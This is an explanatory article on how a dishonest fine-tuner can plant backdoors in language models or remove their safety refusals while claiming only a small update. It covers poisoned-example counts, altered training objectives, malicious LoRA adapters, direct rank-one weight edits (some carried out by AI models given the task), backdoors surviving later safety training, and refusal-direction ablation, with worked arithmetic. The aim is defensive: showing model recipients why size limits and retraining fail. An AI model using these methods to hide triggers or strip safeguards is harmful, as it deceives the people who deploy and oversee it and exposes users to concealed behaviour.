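# Backdoors and silent safety removal by an untrusted fine-tuner who claims only a small update

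## What does a fine-tuner control, and what does "a small update" mean?

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a particular job, such as answering a bank's customers or summarising medical notes. Many organisations leave this work to a contractor, a cloud company, or a stranger who posts a finished model online. The fine-tuner often claims to have changed little, for instance by training only a small add-on. A dishonest fine-tuner can add a hidden behaviour to the model, remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, or swap in a largely different model, and the result may still pass the recipient's tests.

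### Weights, fine-tuning and the update

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. It turns the tokens into lists of numbers and, layer after layer, multiplies those lists by large grids of numbers called weight matrices. The entries in these matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. They store everything the model learned in training, including French grammar and the tendency to decline a request for help with a weapon, and nobody can tell what a single weight does by looking at it.

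Fine-tuning starts from the weights W0 of a trusted base model. The fine-tuner supplies examples of the answers they want. For each weight, a program calculates whether raising or lowering it would make those answers more likely, then moves it slightly in that direction. Hundreds or thousands of these steps produce new weights, W*. The update is the difference, Δ = W* − W0. Fine-tuning can take little time and modest hardware. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned a model of half a billion weights on 10,000 instruction examples in under three hours, using one 6 GB graphics card.

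Δ shows only where the weights ended up. It doesn't list the training examples, and a fine-tuner could produce a Δ without any training by writing new numbers directly into the weights file.

### Three parties and four deceptions

The worry about outsourced training goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a user who sends a network's design to an outside trainer and accepts the returned weights if they reach an agreed accuracy on a private test set. The paper shows, using image classifiers, that the trainer can reach that accuracy and still make the network fail on inputs the trainer chooses.

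Fine-tuning adds a third party between a model's provider and its recipient. The provider releases the base model W0, and the fine-tuner turns it into W* and delivers or serves the result. The recipient, who may be a customer, a platform or an auditor, decides whether to accept it. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes the same three parties, with a trusted provider and an untrusted fine-tuner who holds all the base weights and may change them in any way. This is a strong attacker, but anyone who downloads an open model has the same powers.

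The fine-tuner chooses the data and sets the training objective, the score that training pushes up, and can add a reward for something the recipient never asked for. The fine-tuner can also edit the weights by hand, either after training or instead of it. The fine-tuner then writes the description of the work, which states the base model, the data, the amount of training and the size of the change. Many recipients get no other account of what was done, and nothing guarantees that the description matches the model file.

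These powers allow four deceptions:

- A planted backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a secret condition.
- Removed safety behaviour needs no secret condition. The model simply stops refusing requests that the base model refused. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, use the wider term "safety alignment drift", which also covers a model that starts refusing harmless requests, and they point out that one attack can cause drift and plant a backdoor together.
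- A large replacement described as small leaves the recipient with a model that has little to do with the agreed base. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, give the case of a firm that charges for fine-tuning a strong model and switches to a cheaper one partway through.
- A model can pass validation, the recipient's own testing before acceptance, with damage in chosen places. A translation model might be excellent everywhere except on dosage instructions in one language that the tests leave out.

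A fine-tuner may cheat to save money rather than to cause harm. Jin and colleagues also describe a client who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and receives one pass over 50,000. The resulting model passes rough checks but does worse on rare cases.

### Trigger, attack success rate and clean accuracy

Gu and colleagues put a harmless backdoor in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network works normally unless the image has a small bright mark in the corner, in which case it outputs the next digit up. The mark is the trigger, the condition that activates the backdoor.

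Two numbers describe how well such a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It was 99.52% for the backdoored network and 99.50% for an honestly trained one, so a user who compared the two on ordinary digits and kept the more accurate one would have kept the backdoored network. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears, which was 99.44% here.

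In a language model the trigger is often a phrase, but Li and colleagues also list long templates, themes and cues that carry over between languages. They suggest thinking of a trigger as a pattern in the input. A recipient who does not know the trigger can measure clean accuracy but cannot directly measure the attack success rate.

### Two neighbouring threats

Much of the research on harmful fine-tuning assumes a weaker attacker or a different victim. In the most common set-up, according to Li and colleagues, an outsider secretly adds malicious samples to the training data but does not change the weights directly. The fine-tuner in this set-up is honest and can filter the data or train again.

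Other work studies customers who misuse a provider's fine-tuning service. Such a customer uploads data meant to remove the model's refusals and knows what the resulting model is for. The provider is the one at risk, and it can screen the upload or test the model before serving it. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, also separates these problems into supply-chain attacks and misuse violations.

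Any attack that works in these settings through data alone is also available to an untrusted fine-tuner, who controls the data and everything else. Most of the defences do not carry over, because the party who would filter the data or watch the training run is now the suspect.

### Weights in hand, or only a service

How much a recipient can check depends first on what they receive. A recipient who gets all the weights has white-box access and can run any test privately and, with a copy of W0, compute Δ. If the fine-tuner provides only a hosted service, the recipient has black-box access and can only send text and read the text that comes back. Li and colleagues also describe intermediate cases, in which a defender sees the add-on that fine-tuning produced or the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

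With a hosted proprietary model, one company may provide the base model, fine-tune it and host it, leaving the client with no independent party to ask. Jin and colleagues note that a host can also fine-tune a model faithfully and then answer queries with a different, cheaper one, or return stored answers without running a model at all. This problem does not arise when the client holds the weights, and they regard verification as strictly easier in that case.

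According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from its remaining customers after January 6, 2027, though it will keep running existing fine-tuned models until it retires their base models. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, says that current Microsoft customers can continue to train these two older OpenAI models.

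### Norm, rank and sparsity

The claim that an update is small can refer to at least three different quantities. Take a model with a single weight matrix of nine weights, four of which change in fine-tuning:

```
W0 =  20  10   0     W* =  20  10   0     Δ =  0   0   0
      10  30  20           10  31  22          0   1   2
      10  20  10           10  22  14          0   2   4
```

The Frobenius norm measures the total size of the change. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Δ, which here is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5. That figure means little without the scale of the weights, so researchers often divide it by the norm of the base matrix. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of Earth-observation models, calls this ratio relative weight change. W0 has norm 50, so the relative change is 10%.

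The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it. A single product, the column (0, 1, 2) times the row (0, 1, 2), gives all nine entries of Δ, so Δ has rank 1 out of a possible 3.

Sparsity is the number of weights that the update changes, here 4 of 9, and an update is sparse if that number is small.

Other updates to the same W0 show how far the three can diverge:

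| Update | Norm | Rank | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ as above | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Δ with the entry 4 replaced by 4.1 | 5.08 | 2 | 4 |
| One weight raised by 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Every weight raised by 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 9 |
| Only the three diagonal weights raised by 0.01 | 0.017 | 3 | 3 |

Raising one weight by 50 gives an update as large as the whole base matrix, but that update has rank 1 and changes only one weight. A fine-tuner who can choose how to measure size could truthfully call almost any of these updates small.

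### What LoRA limits

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the rank of the update during training. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues freeze W0 and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update, so that W* = W0 + BA. The pair is called a LoRA adapter. The number of trained values is the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 values, or 0.39% of the full matrix's 16.8 million weights.

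This percentage counts only the values that training adjusts, so it doesn't measure how much of the model changed. Multiplying B by A generally produces a nonzero entry in all 16.8 million places, so the whole matrix can change. The update's norm is also unbounded, since doubling every entry of B doubles the norm and leaves the rank at 8.

A low-rank update can still have a large effect on behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3 to a new task, even though the full rank was 12,288. The *LoRA Primer*, documentation from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning, reports that LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning (training by reward), even at small ranks.

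How the fine-tuner delivers the update also affects what the recipient can check. If the fine-tuner hands over B and A as a separate file, the recipient can read the maximum rank off their shapes and add the product to a trusted copy of W0. Hu and colleagues also describe merging the adapter into the weights, which makes the model no slower than the original. A recipient of the merged model gets an ordinary set of weights, so "rank 8" is again only a claim. Subtracting W0 may not confirm the rank, because model files usually store rounded numbers, and tiny errors can raise the strict rank, as the change from 4 to 4.1 did above.

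### How large ordinary updates are

A promise to keep an update under 5% of the size of the weights rules out very little, because turning a raw text predictor into an assistant can take less than that. Altaf compared seven base models with the instruction-following versions that their makers released, and found updates of 1–13%. In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with published training stages, the first stage of instruction training changed the weights by 9.8%, and the later preference-training and reinforcement-learning stages changed them by less than 0.5% each. Models specialised for code and mathematics differed from their bases by about the full size of the weights.

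Updates of the same norm can have opposite effects. Altaf added random noise to a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B, giving the noise in each matrix the same norm as the real update that turns the model into an assistant. The noise lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, while the real update raised it to 64.5%. This was one model and one test, but one case is enough to show that an update's norm does not determine its effect.

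In practice, too, a sparse update can have high rank. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only 5–30% of the parameters in ten models, while the updates to almost all matrices had nearly full rank. Coarse rounding can erase small changes, so the number of changed weights depends partly on the precision in which they are stored. In Altaf's first runs, which used a low-precision format, 77–98% of the weights never changed.

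All of these measurements depend on using the right W0. Altaf compared the instruction-trained OLMo 2 1B with the main release of its base model and found a cosine similarity of 0.00, whereas related models score close to 1. The true parent was a checkpoint from an earlier phase of training, available only on a side branch. The difference between the two unrelated models still had a rank similar to that of a real fine-tuning update, by one common measure.

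A recipient can set an update policy that limits the norm, rank or sparsity of the changes to each part of the model. Shang and colleagues propose a way to prove cryptographically that an update complies with such a policy, but they state that compliance does not guarantee benign behaviour. For example, a backdoor that fits into a rank-8 update would comply with a rank-8 policy.

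## How does fine-tuning plant a backdoor, and does it survive later training?

A backdoor can fit into a rank-8 update. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted one in Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with about four billion weights, using LoRA adapters of rank 8, 16 and 32. The attack success rate was 100% at each rank, and accuracy on a news-sorting task stayed within two points of a clean model's.

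A fine-tuner who controls the whole pipeline can poison the training examples, alter the training objective, publish a malicious adapter or edit the weights directly. These methods overlap. For example, the adapters in *MetaBackdoor* learned the backdoor from poisoned examples.

### How one training run teaches two behaviours

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the answers in the training set. If some examples contain a trigger and a malicious answer, the loss has two parts:

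```
total loss = loss on ordinary examples + loss on triggered examples
```

If the model began to give the malicious answer everywhere, the second part of the loss would fall, but the first would rise sharply, and the next training steps would undo the change. If the model ignored the trigger, the second part would stay high, and training would keep adjusting the model to lower it. Both parts are low only when the model answers normally without the trigger and maliciously with it. A few triggered examples can be enough to teach this behavior, because they all push the model in the same direction and the trigger almost never occurs in the ordinary examples that might counteract them.

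*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that fix software bugs by running commands, with a backdoor that sends the user's credentials to an attacker. Removing the term for ordinary behaviour from one of the training objectives increased the share of clean inputs on which the model produced the malicious command from 5% to 87%.

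A backdoored model learns only an approximation of the trigger the attacker intended. In *MetaBackdoor*, the trigger is the length of the input, so the text itself contains nothing suspicious, but inputs close to the chosen length sometimes activate the backdoor. Wen and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could easily tell long inputs from short ones using the early layers of a clean model, but less reliably using the last layer. In the backdoored model, the classifier could tell them apart perfectly at every layer, so fine-tuning had preserved information about length that the clean model partly discards.

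### How many poisoned examples it takes

A fine-tuner who poisons the data needs to change nothing else. The training program can be entirely standard.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned examples an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. Their largest experiments were on pretraining, the initial training on web text, where the attacker is an outsider. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

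The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, behaved the same way. Both models still acted normally on clean inputs, and Llama acted normally even when the input contained a similar but incorrect trigger.

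Poisoned examples need not contain harmful answers. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) paired harmful questions containing a trigger with a one-word agreement. They used between 5 and 250 such examples in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000, on Llama models with one and eight billion weights, and tested each model on 100 new questions that the original model had refused. Beyond about 50 poisoned examples, the models agreed almost every time the trigger was present. The share of questions on which the smaller model went on to give harmful content levelled off at around 80% with the trigger, compared with less than 15% without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a similar threshold, but it stopped after agreeing and produced no harmful text.

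Tan and colleagues also tried a version in which the training questions were harmless too, so a content filter would have found nothing to remove. The smaller Llama model still gave harmful answers to about 20% of harmful questions with the trigger, compared with 5% without it.

A fine-tuner who supplies all the data can easily include this many poisoned examples. The counts matter because they make the percentage of clean data a misleading measure of safety. If 50 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, the set is still 99.5% clean, and an auditor who reads 100 examples at random has only about a 40% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. The number needed also varies with the attack. In *MetaBackdoor*, 90 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 91%, with considerable variation between runs.

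### Altering the training objective

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a producer who can modify the loss function, decide when training stops and test the result on any input before publishing it. An audit of the training examples could miss a change to the loss, because the loss is part of the training program.

Zhan and colleagues used a training objective with one term that strengthened the link between the trigger and the malicious command, another that made the link harder for later training to erase, and a third for ordinary behaviour. Removing the third term exposed the backdoor. The whole modification fitted into one low-rank LoRA adapter, which they merged into the weights before release.

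Ordinary behaviour was not fully intact in these experiments, as the 5% rate on clean inputs shows. The earlier step of planting the original backdoor with poisoned examples had done more damage, cutting the number of tasks a 30-billion-weight agent could solve from 101 to 20 out of 300. A recipient who compared the agent with its base model on the same tasks would notice such a drop.

### Publishing a malicious adapter

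A fine-tuner who publishes only an adapter can train it on the advertised task and a backdoor together, and the loss on the advertised task keeps the adapter performing normally on that task. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LoRA-Patch* that standard performance tests are therefore a poor way to find a malicious adapter. They also report that the backdoor distorts the adapter's direction relative to the base model, which a defender can look for.

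If the update comes as a separate adapter, the recipient can be sure of the base weights and the update's maximum rank, but neither rules out a backdoor. In one experiment, the attack success rate was 100% with rank-8 LoRA and 97% with full fine-tuning.

### Writing a backdoor into the weights

The smallest updates come from editing the weights without any training. A common method, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes for changing a stored fact, adds a rank-one matrix to a weight matrix in one layer. The new matrix is W + uvᵀ, where u is a column of numbers and vᵀ is a row. For an input x, which is a list of numbers arriving from the previous layer, the output becomes

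```
(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + u(v · x)
```

The number v · x measures how strongly the input x points in the direction v. If it is zero, the edit has no effect. In the rank-one update from the previous section, u and v are both (0, 1, 2). The input (5, 2, −1) gives v · x = 2 − 2 = 0, so the output is unchanged. The input (0, 1, 2) gives v · x = 5, which adds (0, 5, 10) to the output. If v matches the pattern that a trigger produces inside the model, and ordinary inputs produce almost none of it, the edit changes behaviour only when the trigger is present.

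Finding such a direction used to take expert work, and the results were uneven. Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on modern open ones. Two studies from November 2026 had more success using a language model to find one.

In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model the weights of a smaller model, a small set of labelled reviews and a plain description of the desired backdoor. V4.1 Flash could run test inputs but could not train. Across 18 sessions on models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights, the edited models labelled an average of 99.2% of positive reviews with the trigger as negative. Scores on general tests stayed within 1.7 points of the original models' scores, and weight norms shifted by less than 1%. The average session cost $1.74. In 17 sessions, V4.1 Flash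 made a rank-one change spread across a matrix. In the other, it rewrote a single neuron, changing 6,144 weights, or 0.0005% of the model.

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, imposed tighter limits. Their editors received no task examples and could not run the target model at all. Of the five language models they tried, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets, which were a digit classifier, an image classifier and a small language model that sorts news articles. It changed six weights in the digit classifier. For the language model, Wang and colleagues compared its edits with backdoors from poisoned training:

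| Route | Weights changed | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned full fine-tuning | 99.84% | 94.79% | 94.02% | 100% |
| Poisoned LoRA | 96.66% | 95.35% | 94.86% | 100% |
| Direct edit of the base model | 0.07% | 72.70% | 73.40% | 100% |
| Direct edit after clean full fine-tuning | 0.02% | 94.79% | 94.50% | 100% |
| Direct edit after clean LoRA | 0.11% | 95.35% | 95.16% | 100% |

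Attack success is identical even though the number of changed weights varies by a factor of several thousand. A large number of changed weights doesn't indicate an attack either, since benign full fine-tuning changed more than 99.99% of the weights in the same model.

Both studies used small models and simple behaviours, in which the trigger changes one label to another. A backdoor that makes an agent carry out a series of actions may need a larger edit. Cryptographers have also built backdoors that are provably hidden, at least in some kinds of model.

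### Later training weakens many backdoors

Recipients often train a model further on their own data, which was expected to make many backdoors fade. The best-known evidence against relying on this comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt stated one date and exploitable code when it stated another. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither supervised safety training nor reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers reliably removed the behaviour. Adversarial training, which looks for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains against them, sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled it became less likely to reveal the backdoor.

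Later studies give a more mixed picture. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, first released in December 2025, planted backdoors in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The trigger made a model decline to answer a question about whether a review was positive. They then acted as an honest user, training first on clean examples of the same task and afterwards on mathematics and programming. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.2 1B:

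| Type of backdoor | At release | After clean training on the same task | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples with an arbitrary trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Direct weight edit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Poisoned examples with a trigger chosen for persistence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Clean training nearly removed the first backdoor but had no effect on the third, although both came from poisoned examples. The backdoor made by direct editing was weak from the start, but clean training barely changed it. In the smallest model, even the arbitrary trigger still worked 70% of the time after the first round, so a result for one model does not necessarily carry over to another.

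Zhan and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradients. A gradient lists, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. For one small step of ordinary training,

```
change in backdoor loss ≈ −(step size) × (backdoor gradient · ordinary gradient)
```

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, so the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and ordinary training barely changes the backdoor. If they point the same way, ordinary training strengthens it. The formula holds only for a single small step, but it shows why training on clean data does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Survival also depends on how strong the backdoor was to begin with. Among variants of one seven-billion-weight model with similar gradients, the weakest backdoor kept a 23% success rate after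 clean fine-tuning, while the strongest kept up to 95%.

A fine-tuner can prepare a backdoor to better survive later training. In the bug-fixing agents, supervised training on clean examples cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning on real tasks then left the rate almost unchanged. With the altered objective, the rate in the seven-billion-weight model was 74% after supervised training and 76% after reinforcement learning. That model ended up solving 27 of 300 benign tasks with either backdoor, so its performance on those tasks did not reveal the difference. The altered objective worked less well on the 30-billion-weight model, where the final rate was 36%.

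Even a backdoor planted without special preparation can survive training on an unrelated task. Wen and colleagues took a model with a backdoor that reveals the system prompt (the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot) and fine-tuned it to sort news articles. The attack's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted the articles with 91.55% accuracy, almost the same as the 91.68% for a model that was clean before fine-tuning.

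### Why retraining is a poor test of safety

Further training will probably weaken a carelessly made backdoor in a suspect model, but a recipient who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the backdoor is gone. Accuracy on the new task is easy to measure, but in the news-sorting example it did not reveal a backdoor that still worked 40% of the time.

Even a low remaining success rate may be enough for an attacker. If a backdoor works on 7% of triggered inputs and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can try 32 times has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Longer training can reduce the rate further, but the backdoor did not disappear when Zhan and colleagues continued training the seven-billion-weight model on the same clean data.

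Developers often mix old examples into new training so that a model doesn't forget earlier skills, but this can also preserve a backdoor. Cui and colleagues tested this on a model with a persistent backdoor. When the new training left out the old examples, attack success fell to 67% and accuracy on the original task fell to 81%. When it included clean old examples, accuracy recovered to 88% and attack success returned to 100%.

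Further training can also bring out a backdoor that earlier tests would have missed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for three small models, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer's command line. The backdoor rarely appeared immediately after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the chat format that agents use. It emerged once clean supervised training taught them that format. At the end of training, when the trigger was a detail that occurs naturally on the target's computer, the four-billion-weight model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to insert, the figure was 10.5%. The success rate per attempt is lower than either figure, and could be as low as about 8% for the naturally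 occurring trigger.

A recipient who has the base model and suitable data can more dependably discard the fine-tuner's update and train again from W0. This removes anything the fine-tuner planted, whatever its trigger, but it also discards the work the recipient paid for and does not remove a backdoor that was already in the base model.

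## How small a change is enough to remove a model's safety behaviour?

Removing a model's safety behaviour is easier than planting a backdoor, because the model doesn't have to learn when to misbehave. How much the fine-tuner must change, and whether the change shows in the weights, depends on which part of the approved system produced its safety behaviour.

### Refusals, safety adapters and filters

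During training, most chat models learn to refuse dangerous requests. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so removing it changes them. A recipient who has both the original weights W0 and the fine-tuned weights W* will see a nonzero difference Δ, but honest fine-tuning produces one too, and nothing in Δ marks which entries relate to refusal.

Developers can also put safety training into a separate LoRA adapter that loads on top of the base model. If a fine-tuner leaves this adapter out and the recipient compares the delivered weights with the base model, Δ is zero, which satisfies any limit on norm, rank or sparsity. The omission shows up only as a missing file, or as a difference from the approved version if that version had the adapter merged into its weights.

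An outside filter is a separate program that screens users' requests and the model's answers. It isn't part of the weights, so removing it leaves no trace in them. Only testing the whole running system or inspecting its software can show that the filter is gone. A recipient who relies on tests run with the filter on may receive an unsafe model even though nobody has changed its weights.

### Ten examples or a $200 adapter

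Several teams showed in 2023 that undoing refusal takes little training, as Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) recount in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*. Ten specially written examples were enough for a model behind a commercial fine-tuning service, while open models took a hundred malicious examples and an hour of computing time. A LoRA adapter that cost less than $200 to train reduced the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter chat model to about 1%. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, cites a more recent method that needs only one unlabelled prompt and some reinforcement learning.

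One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A model that begins by agreeing tends to keep complying, so further training only has to change the opening. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists this among several proposed causes. Another is that models easily revert towards what they learned in pretraining, which used far more data than safety training. A third is that refusal depends on a small share of the weights.

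### Three per cent of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of Llama 2 Chat, an open Meta model, with 7 and 13 billion weights. They scored how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and for ordinary tasks, then picked out the weights that mattered only for refusal. Setting these weights, less than 3% of the total, to zero raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original 7-billion-weight model.

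A less selective removal would have been easy to notice. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that scored highest for refusal, without sparing those that ordinary tasks also needed, accuracy fell to about 35%.

Low-rank changes also worked. A change of rank at most six, out of a possible 4,096, led the smaller model to answer 71% of harmful requests and left its accuracy at 58%. The 71% includes any reply without a typical refusal phrase, so some of those replies may have been useless.

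An obvious defence is to forbid changes to the weights that matter most for safety. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the smaller model on ordinary, harmless instructions, which itself weakens refusal:

| Weights frozen during training | Harmful requests answered after 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 94% |
| The 48% most important for safety | 34% | 94% |
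| The 67% most important for safety | 23% | 89% |

Freezing the model's "safety weights" helped against very short training but hardly at all against fine-tuning on 100 examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds new routes around the frozen weights. A policy that forbids updates to these weights would have the same weakness.

### The arithmetic of removing one direction

The best-known way to remove refusal needs no training. Each layer of a model passes the next a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a vector. In many models, harmful requests shift this vector in a consistent direction. Editing the model's matrices so that they can't add anything in that direction makes the model refuse much less often.

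Call the direction s, a column of numbers whose squares add up to 1. For an input x, the part of the output Wx that lies along s is s(sᵀWx). Subtracting this part for every possible input gives a new matrix W′:

```
W′ = W − s sᵀW        Δ = −s sᵀW
```

This is a rank-one change of the same form as the direct backdoor edits, with u = −s and vᵀ = sᵀW.

Take the nine-weight matrix from the earlier examples and s = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then sᵀW = (14, 34, 20), and the edit gives

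```
W =  20  10   0     W′ =  20    10    0     Δ =    0      0      0
     10  30  20           1.6   9.6   8          −8.4  −20.4  −12.0
     10  20  10          −1.2  −7.2  −6         −11.2  −27.2  −16.0
```

This change is very large, equal to 84% of the norm of W. A matrix this small has only three independent directions, and s accounts for most of the norm.

In a language model, each direction is one of thousands. Suppose the matrix has 4,096 outputs, and split them into 4,096 perpendicular directions, one of which is s. Each direction contributes a row like sᵀW, and the squared lengths of these rows add up to the squared Frobenius norm of W. If s carries an average share, it accounts for 1/4096 of the squared norm. The norm of Δ equals the length of the row sᵀW, so

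```
‖Δ‖ / ‖W‖ = √(1/4096) = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%
```

A direction with four times the average share would give 3.1%. However, the edit changes nearly every weight in the matrix by a small amount, because few entries of s are exactly zero.

### A test on a 320-billion-weight model

Earlier tests of this edit had covered models of up to about 70 billion weights. In September 2026 Shi and colleagues reported applying it to GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model from Z.ai with about 320 billion weights. They removed one direction from 12,479 matrices. In the one matrix where they measured the size of the change, it was between 2.15% and 2.79%, somewhat above the 1.6% estimate. Rounding probably explains part of the gap. The model stores most of its weights in a coarse eight-bit format, and rounding the edited weights put back some of what the edit had removed. Repeating the removal left less of the direction behind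 but changed the weights more. Rounding also means the stored update no longer has rank exactly one.

Shi and colleagues tested the edited model on seven sets of harmful requests. The original model had refused between 51% and 100% of each set, and the edited model refused between 8% and 48%. Of the 799 requests, the original refused 546 that the edited model did not, and only two changed the other way. Removing a random direction instead had almost no effect, although they tried only one.

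None of the four capability scores moved by more than one percentage point, but the tests were short, and the results on one of them still allow for a drop of up to 3.7 points. The original model wrongly refused six of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the edited model refused none, so a recipient who tested only for excessive caution would have seen an improvement.

The edit did not remove refusal evenly. On one set of requests, where the original had refused at least 96% in every category, these refusals remained:

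| Subject of the request | Still refused after the edit |
|---|---|
| Violence | 62% |
| Sexual content | 50% |
| Hate and harassment | 48% |
| Disinformation and deception | 38% |
| Non-violent crime | 21% |
| Illegal goods and services | 15% |

Each row is based on fewer than 30 requests, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But another set showed a similar pattern, with no refusals left among 31 requests about cybercrime. A recipient who checked the edited model mainly with violent or sexual requests would still have seen it refuse about half the time. Shi and colleagues also tried removing up to 12 directions chosen for the three most resistant subjects, and 20% to 47% of refusals remained.

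The edit also had to be widespread. Shi and colleagues divided the matrices into three groups and found that editing any one group alone lowered refusal by 2 to 15 percentage points, while editing all three lowered it by 78. A policy that allowed changes to only one group would have blocked most of this edit's effect, but would not necessarily block other methods.

The results come from one model, and another language model judged which replies were refusals. The authors' company had also published the edited model. According to Russinovich, versions with refusal edited out appear within days of the release of almost every popular open model.

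### Refusal occupies several directions

The refusals that survived may depend on other directions. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) removed directions from three smaller models while they were running, rather than from their weights, and recorded how many of 100 harmful requests they still refused:

| Model | Unchanged | Three main directions removed | Three random directions removed |
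|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 54% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 80% | 94% |

Removing a single direction was enough to disable Gemma's safety behaviour. Removing about ten nearly eliminated refusal in Qwen, and removing 20 across a wider range of layers did the same in Llama. The directions that accounted for most of the difference between the base and safety-trained models did not always affect refusal much. In Llama, for example, removing the second-largest direction had almost no effect.

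Removing several directions is still a small update. If an editor removed 20 directions from a matrix of width 4096, and each held an average share of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm, the update would have a rank of at most 20 and a norm √(20/4096), or about 7%, of the original matrix's norm. It would exceed a rank limit of 8 but not a limit of 32.

Developers have tried to make refusal harder to remove, with limited success. Russinovich's own defence assumes that the attacker will succeed, and trains the model to give fluent but wrong answers to hazardous questions once an edit has removed its refusals. In seven of the eight models tested, between 51% and 90% of these answers contained a fatal error. The defence fails if the attacker can get a clean copy of the same model, and repeated sampling can sometimes recover a correct answer.

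### Are harmful updates larger than honest ones?

In the first version of their paper, from April 2026, Shang and colleagues argue that harmful updates are usually larger than honest ones, which would let a recipient catch many of them with a simple size limit. They describe honest updates as small in norm, low in rank and often sparse, and say that harmful ones usually have a larger norm, a higher rank or a denser pattern of changed weights. They argue that backdoors and safety removal typically need coordinated changes across many layers or large changes in particular parts of the weights, so an attacker who stays within a realistic limit would lose much of the attack's effect.

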